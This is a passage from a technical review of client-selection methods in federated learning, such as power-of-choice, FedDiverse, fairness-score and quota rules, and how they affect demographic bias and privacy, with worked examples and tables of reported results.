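These are some of the largest gains from any selection rule in this report, and because the measure gives rare labels full weight, they suggest that the model got much better at recognising uncommon conditions. But labels are what a model predicts, and demographic groups can differ in other ways. If women and men have the same mix of diagnoses, FLIPS puts them in the same clusters and does nothing to balance the sexes in the cohort, even if the same disease looks different in their data. Bhope and colleagues measured accuracy by label and didn't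 compare groups of patients.

### Choosing the clients with the highest loss

The third family selects clients that the current model serves badly. The best-known example is power-of-choice, from Cho, Wang and Joshi (2020), in *Client Selection in Federated Learning: Convergence Analysis and Power-of-Choice Selection Strategies*. Each round has three steps:

1. The server draws d candidates at random, with clients that hold more data more likely to be drawn.
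2. It sends them the current model, and each one reports the model's average loss on its data.
3. The m candidates with the highest losses train the model.

If d equals m, every candidate trains and the rule is ordinary random selection. A larger d favours high loss more strongly. To save work, one variant estimates the loss from a small batch of examples, and another reuses the loss each client reported the last time it trained. The second variant, like Oort, needs a record for every client.

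Cho and colleagues proved a bound on how far the model is from the lowest possible average loss after T training steps. Leaving some constants unexpanded, it is

expected excess loss ≤ (C₁/ρ̄ + C₂) / (T + γ) + (8LΓ / 3μ) × (ρ̃/ρ̄ − 1)

The selection skew, ρ, is based on how much worse each client does with the shared model than with the best model for its own data. It is the average of this gap over the selected clients, divided by the average over all clients. Random selection has a skew of 1, and favouring high loss raises it. In the bound, ρ̄ is the smallest possible skew for any model, and ρ̃ is the largest possible skew when measured at the best shared model. Γ is how much worse clients do on average by sharing one model instead of each having its own. L and μ describe how sharply the losses curve, and C₁, C₂ and γ don't depend on the selection rule.

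The first term shrinks as training goes on, and it starts smaller when ρ̄ is large, so favouring high loss speeds up training. The second term contains no T, so more training doesn't remove it. It is zero for random selection, where both skews are 1, and when one model is best for every client, which makes Γ zero. Otherwise training may settle on a model other than the one with the lowest average loss, which Cho and colleagues call the bias of the solution.

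For a neglected group, that bias may be exactly what is needed. Take the one-parameter example again, with 80% of clients in group A, 20% in group B, and losses of w² and (1 − w)². Suppose the server picks one client per round from d candidates and the model moves in small steps. As long as B has the higher loss, the server picks someone from B whenever there is one among the candidates, which happens with probability 1 − 0.8^d:

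| Candidates | B's share of updates | Loss for A | Loss for B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (random) | 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.186 |
| 3 | 49% | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.243 |
| 4 or more | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 |

With four or more candidates, B's share would exceed half, but then A's loss would exceed B's and the server would select A instead. The model therefore stays near 0.5, and the gap closes without the server being told who belongs to which group. The average loss rises, and this increase is the bias in the theorem.

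Cho and colleagues looked only at overall results, so their tests don't show whether this happens with real data. With 100 clients sharing Fashion-MNIST very unevenly and three selected per round, power-of-choice with six candidates reached 76.5% accuracy, compared with 64.9% for random selection. It reached 60% accuracy in 89 rounds, while random selection took 234. Even with ten clients per round, random selection reached only 71.2%. Using more candidates worked less well on these uneven data, which Cho and colleagues attribute to too much bias.

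### High loss can also mean bad data

A better model could remove part of a client's loss, but the rest would remain even with the best model for that client. The theorem's definition of skew subtracts the part that would remain. The selection rule ranks clients by their total loss because the server doesn't have the lowest loss each client could reach, and so can't subtract it.

This matters when some clients have noisy data. Suppose random mistakes in B's labels add 0.3 to its loss for every possible model. With enough candidates, the server now keeps favouring B until w reaches 0.65, where the two total losses are equal. A's loss is then 0.42, while the avoidable part of B's loss is only 0.12. The rule has made the model considerably worse for four-fifths of the clients because of label mistakes that no model could fix. If the mistakes were in A's labels instead, the model would settle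 at 0.35 and B would remain worse off.

A person whose dialect the model has hardly seen and a person whose child types nonsense on the phone can both produce a high loss. One way to tell these cases apart is to check whether the loss falls after the model trains on similar data. Cho and colleagues suggest capping the loss or using a different fairness-based score in the third step, but leave both to future work. A cap would limit the influence of extremely noisy clients, but also that of people the model serves extremely badly.

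Some rules treat the same kind of evidence as a reason to select a client less often. FairEquityFL suspends clients when results get worse in the rounds they join. FedPNS makes a client less likely to be selected if its update conflicts with the others. This protects the model from bad data, but it could also shut out minorities, whose updates are the most likely to conflict with the rest.

### Testing the rules on the worst-served group

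Németh, Fanì and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Driven Learning*, compared rules from all three families by worst-group accuracy, which makes their study the most relevant one here. Their own rule, FedDiverse, selects clients whose data are unbalanced in different ways. They consider three kinds of imbalance, where Y is the label and A is some other attribute, such as the background of a photo:

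- Class imbalance, 1 − H(Y)/log|Y|: some labels are much more common than others.
- Attribute imbalance, 1 − H(A)/log|A|: some backgrounds are much more common than others.
- Spurious correlation, 2 I(Y; A)/(H(Y) + H(A)): the background gives away the label, so the model may learn the background instead.

H is entropy, which is highest when all values are equally common, and I is mutual information. |Y| and |A| are the numbers of possible values of Y and A. Each score runs from 0 to 1. A client with 180 photos of one dog breed and 20 of another, with both breeds split equally between beach and snow, scores 0.53, 0 and 0.

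Clients have labels for their data but usually not the attribute, so they estimate it. After a first round of ordinary training, each client trains a deliberately biased model that relies on easy patterns. The examples this model gets right mostly follow these patterns, and the ones it gets wrong mostly don't. The client uses this split to train a second model that predicts the attribute, then calculates its three scores and sends them to the server.

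The server picks the first client at random, with higher odds for clients that have a strong spurious correlation. It then picks the client whose scores differ most from the first client's. The third is the client that best supplies the kind of imbalance the first two lack. The server repeats these steps, changing the order of the three kinds of imbalance, until the cohort is full.

Németh and colleagues tested the rules on seven image datasets with 24 to 100 clients, selecting nine or twelve per round. A group is a combination of label and attribute, such as waterbirds photographed on land. The table gives accuracy for the worst-served group, averaged over three runs:

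| Dataset | Random | Round robin | FedDiverse | Power-of-choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, background linked to type | 42.4% | 41.2% | 54.1% | 56.8% |
| Two dog breeds, background linked to breed | 86.3% | 87.1% | 88.0% | 89.1% |
| Two dog breeds, one rare | 87.6% | 87.6% | 89.9% | 89.0% |
| Two dog breeds, one background rare | 85.9% | 86.2% | 87.3% | 86.9% |
| Four dog breeds, background linked to breed | 84.0% | 83.5% | 86.1% | 83.5% |
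| Digits, colour linked to label | 92.0% | 93.5% | 94.0% | 92.9% |
| Two dog breeds, one rare, 100 clients | 87.0% | 85.5% | 91.2% | 89.9% |

Giving clients equal turns made almost no difference, as round robin and random selection both averaged 80.7% over the seven datasets. FedDiverse averaged 84.4% and power-of-choice 84.0%. Much of their advantage over random selection comes from the bird photos, and many of the other differences are about as large as the variation between runs. FedPNS did worse than random selection on four of the six datasets where it could be used, which supports the concern about avoiding clients that disagree with the rest.

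On the bird photos, most of the gap between average and worst-group accuracy was already in the data, and selection didn't remove it. The training data contained 3,498 landbirds on land but only 56 waterbirds on land. When Németh and colleagues trained a model on all the photos in one place, its accuracy was 82.4% on average and 55.1% for the worst-served group. The training methods differed, so the comparison is rough, but FedDiverse and power-of-choice seem to have recovered what was lost by training on a few clients at a time. Changing how the server applied the updates also helped. With random selection, it raised worst-group accuracy from 31.7% to 42.4%, nearly as much as FedDiverse then added on top of that.

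### From backgrounds to groups of people

The groups in that study are types of picture, but the mechanism could apply to people. If most patients with heart disease in the training data are men, a model may learn to use signs of being male as a shortcut, as the bird model used water. A selection rule that weakens such shortcuts could help women with heart disease.

FedDiverse would be harder to apply to phones, because it relies on clients that hold a mixture of groups, as a hospital does, and a phone usually has one owner. If the attribute is the owner's sex, which doesn't vary within a phone, every phone has an attribute imbalance of 1 and a spurious correlation of 0, so those two scores couldn't guide selection. In practice the method would probably detect some other pattern in the owner's data, which may have nothing to do with demographic groups.

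The poor results for equal turns may not carry over to real phones. Németh and colleagues' clients were always available, so random selection already gave them roughly equal turns and round robin could change little. Real phones take part much less evenly, so a queue could help groups whose enrolled phones are seldom available, but none of these studies tested one on clients whose availability was linked to their data.

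High loss is the most direct signal of the three, since it shows that the model performs poorly for someone. Selecting for it is plausible where labels are reliable and the groups need different things from the model. Selecting for varied data is safer where labels are noisy, but it helps a demographic group only if the group's labels or updates differ noticeably from those of other groups. None of the experiments in this section compared the finished model's accuracy between groups of people, so any claim that one of these rules reduces demographic bias rests on analogy.

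When Németh and colleagues calculated each client's FedDiverse scores from the true attributes instead of the estimated ones, worst-group accuracy on the bird photos rose from 54.1% to 58.9%.

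## Selecting by demographic group, region or fairness score

An operator that knows its users' sex, ethnicity or region can use that information when it selects clients. It can reserve a quota of places for each group. It can score each client by how evenly that client's own model treats the groups, and prefer clients with good scores. Or it can choose a complete set of clients before training begins, based on their combined data.

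Quotas and fairness scores both aim to reduce demographic bias, but they can favour different clients. Suppose the clients are US states and the concern is bias against Black residents. A quota would bring in more data from states where many Black people live. A fairness score would favour states whose models make similar predictions for Black and White residents, and some of those states may have hardly any Black residents.

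### Quotas by group or region

To apply a quota, the server sorts the available clients into groups, sets the number of places for each group, and draws at random within each group. Suppose 10,000 phones are available for 100 places, and 1,500 of them are older phones. In a uniform draw, every phone has a 1% chance of being selected, so older phones get about 15 places. Reserving 30 places for older phones raises each older phone's chance to 2% and lowers each newer phone's to 0.82%.

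A quota for invitations doesn't guarantee the same share of updates. In the earlier example of an app with a million users, 72% of invited older phones finished in time, compared with 90% of newer ones. If older phones received 30 of every 100 invitations, they would produce 25.5% of the updates. To raise that to 30%, the server would have to send them about 35 of every 100 invitations, or keep inviting more of them until it had enough updates, which would make the round longer.

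Regional quotas have to allow for the time of day, because phones in one region tend to charge during the same hours. If every round had to include every region, many rounds would have to wait until night for some region's phones. An operator could instead set the quota for a whole day of rounds. The operator also needs correct information about each phone's region, and the Indian phones in Google's North American search model show that a language setting is a poor substitute.

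Quotas get harder to fill as the groups get narrower. Two sexes, five age bands and ten regions make 100 combinations, so a round of 100 phones would have one place for each combination. Some combinations would probably have no phone available.

Deciding how large a quota should be is also hard. In the one-parameter example, a proportional share left the minority far worse off, and a share large enough to close the gap raised the average loss. Shi and colleagues likewise warn in their 2021 survey that oversampling clients from particular groups biases the global model towards those clients' data and makes it perform worse.

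Experiments by Alloula and colleagues suggest that a realistic quota would raise the model's accuracy for a group by at most two or three percentage points, and sometimes not at all.

### Choosing states by how fair their models look

Bouzamoucha, Ktata and Zhioua (2025), in *Fair Client Selection in Federated Learning*, tested fairness scores on US census data. Their clients were the 50 states, and the model predicted whether a person had a job. They kept only the data on Black and White residents and scored each state by the SPD of its local model. They define SPD with the opposite sign from the heart-check example, so a positive value means the model predicts a job more often for White people than for Black people.

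They compared five ways of selecting states:

| Selection | SPD of the global model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.140 | 0.79 |
| States with the highest SPD | 0.600 | 0.75 |
| States with the lowest SPD | −0.350 | 0.77 |
| States with an SPD near zero | 0.030 | 0.80 |
| States with the highest average reward | 0.046 | 0.82 |

The reward-based rule learns which states to pick as training goes on. After each round, every state that took part gets a reward based on how fair the new global model is relative to the state's own model, and on how much accuracy has improved. The server updates the state's average:

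new average = old average + (latest reward − old average) / number of turns

It then selects the states with the highest averages. Researchers call this kind of problem a multi-armed bandit, after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines by playing them.

The rewards can't show precisely which states helped. All the states in a round contribute to the same global model and get the same credit for its fairness and accuracy, so their rewards differ only because their local models differ. Bouzamoucha and colleagues write that their method prioritizes clients with under-represented demographics, but the reward doesn't measure how many members of any group a client has.

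The results for the extreme rules are the strongest evidence here that selection matters. An SPD of 0.600 could mean, for example, that the model predicts a job for 70% of White people and 10% of Black people. Choosing different states changed the SPD from 0.600 to −0.350, which is hard to attribute to chance.

The improvements over random selection are much smaller. The reward-based rule reduced the SPD by 67% and raised accuracy by three percentage points. Choosing states with an SPD near zero reduced the SPD slightly more, so the rewards seem to have helped accuracy rather than fairness.

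A lower SPD doesn't always mean a better model, because Black and White people may have different employment rates. But Bouzamoucha and colleagues found that EOD and several measures of accuracy improved along with the SPD over the rounds, so it's less likely that the model reached parity by making more mistakes.

A bigger uncertainty is whether they tested the model on residents of all 50 states or only of the selected ones. They report one SPD and one accuracy for each rule without specifying this. If they tested only on the selected states, the model could look fairer because those states were easier to treat fairly, and the result would show nothing about Black residents elsewhere.

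### When three picks in ten were random

Bouzamoucha and colleagues recognise that always choosing the best-scoring states means the same states keep taking part, the training data become less varied, and the model never learns from useful data in the other states. They therefore tested a version that chose seven states by reward and three at random in each round. Accuracy settled at around 0.82, but the SPD returned to between 0.14 and 0.15, no better than with random selection alone.

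Surprisingly, filling just three of the ten places at random cancelled the whole improvement. If the SPD were an average over the ten places, with seven at 0.046 and three at 0.140, it would be about 0.074.

One possible reason is that states differ in size. If the server weights each state by its number of records, as Federated Averaging does, three large states can outweigh seven small ones. If the three random picks had 70,000 records each and the other seven states had 10,000 each, the random picks would supply 75% of the weight.

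The low SPD without random picks may also have depended on which states the rule tried early. If untried states start with an average reward of zero, and the first ten states all get positive rewards, a rule that always picks the states with the highest averages will keep choosing those ten. The SPD of 0.046 would then come from one favourable set of states, and another starting set could have given a different result.

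Chance could also explain part of the difference, since Bouzamoucha and colleagues don't mention repeating any runs. Their confidence interval of 0.105 to 0.193 around a mean SPD of 0.149 describes variation between rounds and clients, not how much the result would change with different random picks or starting parameters. Running each rule several times would show whether the improvement is reliable and whether a few random picks remove it.

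Bouzamoucha and colleagues present the method as improving both demographic fairness and participation fairness, but neither version they tested improved both. One had a low SPD but concentrated turns on the states with the highest rewards, while the other gave other states a chance to participate but was no fairer by SPD than random selection.

The published algorithm adds randomness differently, which matters for reproducing the method. In each round, it either picks every state at random, with some probability, or picks every state by reward. If that probability were 30%, most rounds would contain no random picks, so the SPD might behave differently.

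### Why a state is not a phone

A state can calculate an SPD from its own residents' records, but a phone with one owner can't. Bouzamoucha and colleagues describe their method as simple enough for environments with limited computing power. That is true of the arithmetic, but a faster phone still couldn't calculate an SPD from one owner's data.

The reward-based rule also requires the same clients to take part repeatedly. With ten of 50 states taking part in each round, a state gets a turn every five rounds on average, so the server can gradually learn whether it is worth choosing. A phone will probably train a given model at most once, so the server would usually have no chance to use what it learned about that phone. An operator also can't keep choosing the same ten phones, because their owners unplug them and leave home. Selection among phones is therefore unavoidably somewhat random,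 which makes the disappointing result with three random picks more relevant than the best result in the table.

An operator could score regions instead of individual phones. It could average the updates from each region into a regional model, collect the counts needed to calculate that model's SPD, and select more phones from regions that score well. This would be much closer to the census experiment. But people in regions with poor scores would have their phones selected less often because of where they live, and each region would need enough phones from every group to give a reliable score.

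### What a local score can miss

A client with few people from one group can get a good score by luck. Suppose a state's test data include 20 Black residents and the model predicts that half of them have jobs. The standard error of that rate is 0.11, so a state whose true SPD is zero could easily score 0.1 in either direction. Selecting clients with scores near zero will therefore exclude some fair models and include some unfair ones.

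Even exact local scores don't show whether the global model is fair. In the earlier example of two lenders, each had an SPD of zero but the overall SPD was −0.8. In *Fairis*, Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026) prove that every client can also have an EOD of zero while the EOD over all clients' combined data is 49/50.

A fairness score based on one attribute can also miss bias by another. Corbucci and colleagues found that in census data on income, some states were more biased by sex and others by marital status. Heilmann, Corbucci and colleagues (2026) criticise researchers for assuming that every client has the same kind of bias. In their simulations, two clients can both be biased by race, one against African Americans and the other against Asian Americans. Bouzamoucha and colleagues' score compares only Black and White residents, so a state could score zero and still have a model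 that is unfair to Asian residents or women.

Trivedi and colleagues also tested whether preferring clients with good scores improves the global model. Their method, Fairis, keeps every client but gives more weight to those with a low local EOD:

weight of client k = (η − F_k) / Σ (η − F_j), summed over all clients j

F_k is the absolute value of client k's local EOD, and η is a setting slightly above 1. If three clients have F_k values of 0.85, 0.22 and 0.18 and η is 1.01, their weights are 9%, 44% and 47%. This is similar to selecting only the two clients that look fair, except that the third still has a small influence.

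In the table, five clients trained a shared model on data about credit or income. Trivedi and colleagues ran each method with clients otherwise weighted equally and with clients weighted by their number of records, so the effect of the fairness score is visible separately. The figures are EODs averaged over three runs, and lower is fairer:

| Data | Equal weights | Equal weights, with score | Weights by size | Weights by size, with score |
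|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.252 | 0.252 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| Taiwanese credit | 0.304 | 0.231 | 0.161 | 0.087 |
| US income | 0.194 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.221 |

The score helped with the Taiwanese data, except when ten clients shared only part of the model, where it made the results slightly worse. It made little or no difference with the other two datasets. Results also varied widely within each setting, and Trivedi and colleagues conclude that no weighting rule is consistently best on ordinary data. These results are less encouraging than those from the census experiment, although reducing a client's weight is milder than excluding the client.

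Scores can also fail when clients calculate them on their own training examples, as happened with the German data. The clients had only 1,000 records between them, and each client's model memorised its training examples. A model that makes no mistakes on those examples has an EOD of zero on them, so every client reported a perfect score. An operator can reduce this problem by having clients calculate their scores on records they didn't use for training.

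Clients could also lie about their scores. A hospital that wants to stay in a federation has a reason to report a low one. Trivedi and colleagues assume honest reporting, and point out that confirming who sent a score doesn't show that the sender calculated it correctly.

Even honestly reported scores can favour the wrong client. In one test with three clients, one trained its model to widen the gap between groups. On the Taiwanese data, a moderately strong attack cut that client's weight to 54% below an equal share. On the income data, the same attack left the client with slightly more than an equal share, because the other two clients had even worse scores.

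### Excluding biased clients can exclude the people they harm

Demographic groups are often concentrated in particular clients. Trivedi and colleagues argue that excluding a biased client may exclude the minority that suffers from the bias. Suppose ten states each have 1,000 residents in the training data. Seven states have 20 Black residents each, and three have 300 each. If the server excludes those three because their local models are the most biased, it loses the data of 900 of the 1,040 Black residents. Black residents' share of the data falls from 10.4% to 2%, a representation ratio of 0.19.

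This could make the model worse for Black residents in all ten states, including the seven whose models looked fair. Bouzamoucha and colleagues' results don't show whether something similar happened in their experiment. They plotted each state's racial mix but didn't report the mix of the states each rule selected, or the model's accuracy for Black residents.

Leaving clients out can also reduce overall accuracy. Tsai, Yen and Chen (2026) note in *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning* that excluding clients with unusual or noisy data may help training, but heavily biased selection may harm it.

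Excluding biased clients may still be justified, because Chang and Shokri found that a few of them can make the model significantly less fair for the whole federation. If a lender has rejected qualified Black applicants for years, its records include many Black people, but a model trained on its labels learns to reject them. Including that lender increases Black people's representation in the data but may still harm them. The better choice depends on whether bad labels or too little data about a group made the client's model biased.

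Trivedi and colleagues reduce a biased client's weight but never set it to zero. They contrast this with FairFed, Ezzeldin and colleagues' method, which adjusts weights by comparing local with global fairness. In one test, FairFed set a client's weight to zero. That client was the attacker, but an honest client that serves a minority could lose all its weight in the same way and would then have no influence on later rounds.

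A client guaranteed a positive weight may still have little influence. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that a client with a weight of 0.005 contributes little to any single round. In the ten-state example, if the three excluded states were each included again with a weight of 0.005, Black residents' share of the total weight would rise only from 2% to 2.4%. Trivedi and colleagues also note that the objection assumes groups are concentrated in particular clients, which isn't always true. If every state had the same racial mix, leaving out three wouldn't change any group's share.

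An operator could also combine a quota with a fairness score. In the ten-state example, it could reserve three of every ten places for the three states with many Black residents, and use scores only to divide those places among them. Black residents would then keep their 10.4% share if the states had equal weights, and the state with the fairest model of the three would get the most turns. Bouzamoucha and colleagues didn't test a combination like this or any fixed regional shares, even though their clients are regions.

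### Choosing the whole federation before training

Scoring clients separately does not account for how their data combine. In *Choose Wisely and Privately*, Bendoukha, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) look for a group of clients whose combined data would be useful and fair, and choose it before training starts. Each client sends the server contingency tables, which count how many of its records have each combination of values, such as women who got a referral. The tables contain random noise for differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what they can reveal about any one person.

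The server uses the tables to calculate the mutual information between columns of the data. Strong links between the inputs and the answer make the data useful for prediction, but a strong link between sex and the answer suggests bias. Bendoukha and colleagues combine both measures into a single score for each possible federation of a fixed size.

Suppose two hospitals have these records of past referrals:

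| Hospital | Women referred | Men referred | Mutual information between sex and referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.12 bits |
| South | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.12 bits |
| Both together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 0 bits |

A rule that scored the hospitals separately would reject both. A rule that scored their combined data could accept them as a pair, so it is less likely to exclude a client only because its own data are skewed. It could also detect when clients look fair separately but not together, as in the two-lender example.

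There are too many possible federations to check them all. For example, there are more than ten billion ways to choose ten clients from 50. Bendoukha and colleagues therefore use simulated annealing, a search method that starts with one federation and repeatedly makes small changes to it, such as swapping one client for another. It keeps changes that improve the score. To avoid getting stuck too early, it also accepts some changes that worsen the score, but fewer as the search goes on.

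According to the abstract, the chosen federations produced faster, fairer and more accurate models than uniform sampling on four benchmarks, even when the comparison used advanced methods for combining updates or sampling clients. The abstract doesn't give the size of the improvements. Clients outside the federation also save computation and expose less of their data, because they don't train a model and send updates that the server would mostly ignore.

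But balanced totals don't guarantee a fair model. If other inputs reveal which hospital a patient attends, the model could learn to favour men at North and women at South, even though the combined table shows no link between sex and referral. Fixing the federation before training also excludes the unselected clients for the whole run, so an operator should check which groups those clients serve.

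This approach suits hospitals better than phones. A hospital can stay in a federation for months, and its tables cover enough people that the counts remain meaningful with noise added. A phone's table would cover only one person and be almost all noise, and many of the chosen phones would be unavailable when training started.

### Methods that use "bias" in another sense

Some selection methods meant to reduce bias don't deal with demographic groups. *BACSA* (Yadav and Bor-Yaliniz, 2024) proposes a "bias-aware" method for healthcare, where bias means that a client has many examples of some labels and few or none of others. The server estimates each client's mix of labels from the last layer of its trained model, then selects clients that together have a balanced mix. The method also discourages the server from choosing the same clients too often.

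They tested it with 20 simulated hospitals, selecting five per round. Each hospital had CIFAR-10 images with only some of the ten labels. Accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 57.6% for ordinary Federated Averaging and 73.2% when every client took part. They also estimated label mixes for chest X-rays, but didn't have time to train a model on them. None of this shows whether the method would treat men and women, or patients of different ethnicities, more equally.

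Yadav and Bor-Yaliniz present the method as protecting privacy because hospitals don't have to share their label counts. But the server estimates those counts, which could reveal what conditions a hospital treats.

FairFL, a method from 2020, does compare groups. *Training Fair Models in Federated Learning without Data Privacy Infringement* (2021) describes it as reducing the difference in F1 score between two groups. The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms:

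F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

In the first heart-check example, with ten women and ten men, the F1 score is 0.57 for women and 0.80 for men, a gap of 0.23, while the EOD is −0.3. The two measures differ because F1 also counts offers of the check to people who don't need it, so a method that closes the F1 gap may leave a gap in true positive rates.

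Federated learning can also reduce demographic bias while selecting clients at random. *Towards Fairness in Provably Communication-Efficient Federated Recommender Systems* (2024) tested a recommender on two film-rating datasets, with about 35% of clients taking part. The method addresses group bias through how the clients and the server update the model. It reduced demographic bias, measured by age and gender, by about 40% and improved accuracy.

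## Learning group membership and paying the privacy cost

An operator that wants more updates from a group has to find out who belongs to it, but federated learning is designed to keep that information on people's phones. The operator can ask people, guess from data it already has, collect answers with noise deliberately added, or add up encrypted answers. The group's members then lose some privacy by sending more updates.

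### Asking people or guessing

People's own answers are probably more accurate than guesses, but many people won't answer. Suppose a minority is 20% of users, and 30% of its members answer a question about their ethnicity, compared with 60% of everyone else. The minority then makes up only 11% of the answers, so an operator that bases its quota on these answers will set it at about half the minority's true share. The operator also can't count the 70% of the minority who didn't answer toward the quota.

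Device models and regions are already in the operator's logs. They work well when the concern is old phones or remote regions, but less well as proxies for social groups. In the European capital that Zanella and colleagues studied, low-tier phones were only slightly more common in deprived neighbourhoods. Doubling those phones' share of updates would raise the share supplied by the more deprived half of the city from 50% to about 50.6% at most.

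### Noisy answers

Randomised response is a survey technique in which people randomise their answer to a sensitive question before giving it. Alam, Shukla and Rao (2023), in *Near-optimal Differentially Private Client Selection in Federated Settings*, credit it to Warner and use it to hide whether a client wants to take part in a round. It also works for questions about group membership.

Suppose each phone sends its owner's true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer with probability 1/4. Of 10,000 phones, 1,000 belong to members of group B. On average, the answers are:

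| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| In group B | 750 | 250 |
| Not in group B | 2,250 | 6,750 |
| Total | 3,000 | 7,000 |

The operator sees 30% yes answers and can work backwards:

true share = (share of yes answers − 0.25) / 0.5 = (0.30 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 10%

The standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, which is good enough for setting a quota. Each person can also plausibly deny their answer. Differential privacy (DP) measures this protection with a number, ε, such that changing one person's data can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. A smaller ε means more privacy. Here a yes is three times as likely from a member of B as from anyone else, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

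The answers are much less useful for choosing individual phones. Only a quarter of the phones that answered yes belong to B, so choosing only from these phones would raise B's share of the updates to just 25%. To raise it from 10% to 20%, the operator would have to give phones that answered yes 77 of every 100 places. The 250 members of B whose phones answered no would then be chosen about a third as often as under a uniform draw.

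If phones sent the true answer 95% of the time, 68% of the yes answers would come from B, but ε would rise to 2.9. Each phone should randomise once and reuse that answer, because if it randomised again every round, the server could work out the true answer by seeing which one came up most often.

### Adding up encrypted answers

Pentyala and colleagues avoid most of this noise with secure multiparty computation, in which several servers calculate a result together without seeing the data. Suppose a phone's secret is 1, for yes. The phone splits it into three random numbers whose sum ends in 01, such as 37, 85 and 79, which add up to 201. Each of three servers gets a different pair of these numbers. No server can work out the secret alone, although any two together could. The servers can still add up the numbers from all the phones to find the total of the secrets.

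Their system, PrivFairFL, can use such totals before training:

1. Each client sends the servers its secretly split group and its numbers of positive and negative examples.
2. The servers count the examples for each combination of group and label. They add random noise that no single server knows.
3. They publish a weight for each combination, equal to the total number of examples divided by four times that combination's count.

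For the 100 women and 100 men in the second heart-check example, a woman who needs the check would get a weight of 200 / (4 × 20) = 2.5, and a woman who doesn't would get 0.625. Every man would get a weight of 1. Each of the four combinations of sex and need would then have the same total weight.

PrivFairFL can also work after training, by choosing a separate decision threshold for each group. Pentyala and colleagues tested both versions on an advertising dataset with 75 clients and a film ratings dataset with 109. They report the difference between the groups' true positive rates and the ratio of those rates. Together these imply the rates themselves, but only approximately, because the published figures are averages of three runs. These are the results for the advertising dataset, with an ε of 1.

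| Method | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rate | Implied rates for the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federated learning | 85.0% | 0.089 | 5% and 14% |
| DP noise in training only | 85.2% | 0.070 | 1% and 8% |
| Weights from randomised answers | 83.5% | 0.036 | 14% and 17% |
| PrivFairFL, weights | 83.6% | 0.018 | 15% and 17% |
| PrivFairFL, thresholds | 85.2% | 0.008 | 1% and 2% |

The thresholds produce the smallest gap, but apparently only because the model finds almost no positive cases in either group. The weights seem to improve the model for both groups. They also leave a gap half the size of the one left by weights from randomised answers, except on the film ratings, where the two gaps were equal.

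Calculating the weights took less than four seconds in every setting. The thresholds took between 40 minutes and almost 14 days, depending on the dataset, the number of servers and how much cheating by servers the method had to withstand.

The noise PrivFairFL adds to its counts is only large enough to hide a change of one, so it protects a single training example rather than a person. If someone with 300 examples changed group, the counts would change by 300. An operator that wants the size of each group for a quota can avoid this problem by counting each phone once.

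### Using a quota without a list of members

The operator can use encrypted totals to decide how large a quota should be, but not which phones to invite. One solution is to have each phone make the draw itself, as in Apple's system. The server could publish a 4% chance of selection for group B and a 1% chance for everyone else, and each phone would use the chance for its owner's group.

Taking part would then reveal something about a phone's owner. Of the 10,000 phones in the earlier example, about 40 from B and 90 others would join a round. Joining would raise the server's estimate of the chance that a phone belongs to B from 10% to 31%.

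None of these methods checks whether people's answers are true. Secure computation can protect against dishonest servers, but it still includes false answers in the total. Suppose a saboteur controls 100 of the 9,000 phones outside B. Those phones would normally supply about 0.8% of the updates, but the saboteur could raise that to 3% by claiming they belong to B. A client can misreport its fairness score in the same way. Limiting each phone's turns reduces the damage, and an operator can look for false claims by comparing each group's reported size with census figures.

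### What secure aggregation hides

Even when the server knows nothing about groups, the updates themselves can reveal private data. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates. In a simplified version, each pair of phones agrees on a random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three phones have updates of 2, 3 and 4. The first and second agree on 50, the first and third on 20, and the second and third on 70:

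- The first phone sends 2 + 50 + 20 = 72.
- The second sends 3 − 50 + 70 = 23.
- The third sends 4 − 20 − 70 = −86.

The server adds these up and gets 9, the correct total, without learning any of the three updates. But many selection rules need exactly the information that this method hides:

| Selection rule | What the server needs from each client |
|---|---|
| Uniform draw | Nothing about its data |
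| Round robin | Its past turns |
| Quota | Its group or region |
| Power-of-choice, Oort | Its loss |
| DivFL, LongFed | Its gradient |
| FairFedCS | How its update changed accuracy |
| Fairness scores | The SPD or EOD of its local model |

The first three rules work with secure aggregation. A rule based on loss or fairness scores works only if clients send those numbers separately, in a form the server can read. Pentyala and colleagues criticise several fairness methods for relying on this, because such numbers leak information about a client's data. For example, a high loss on a keyboard model could suggest that someone writes in a minority dialect.

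A phone could instead compare its own loss with a threshold set by the server and join only if its loss is higher, but joining would then reveal that its loss is high. Another option is to add up updates separately for each region, but with 100 phones in ten regions, each sum would cover only ten people. FLIPS, which groups clients by their labels, does the sensitive calculation inside a trusted execution environment, so the operator has to trust the hardware instead.

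Sums can leak private data too. If the total loss of 100 phones is 62.0 and the total for 99 of them is 61.2, the remaining phone's loss is 0.8. Pentyala and colleagues make this objection to FairFed, which encrypts what clients send but doesn't protect the totals. An operator has to add noise to the totals to prevent this leak.

### More turns mean less privacy

To train with DP, the server limits the size of each client's update and adds random noise to the sum. Each turn still reveals a little about the client. Zero-concentrated DP measures this loss with a number called ρ, which simply adds up over turns. The standard conversion to ε is

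ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

where δ is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails. Suppose each turn costs a ρ of 0.01 and δ is one in a million. The last column shows how sure an attacker could become that someone's data were used, starting from 50% and ignoring δ:

| Turns | Total ρ | ε | Attacker's highest certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 68% |
| 4 | 0.04 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 16 | 0.16 | 3.1 | 96% |

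In the one-parameter example, each minority client had to take part four times as often as each majority client to close the gap. If majority clients take part four times and minority clients 16 times, the minority clients get about twice the ε, so the group the operator is trying to help has a weaker privacy guarantee. These values of ε are upper limits, and a real attacker may learn much less.

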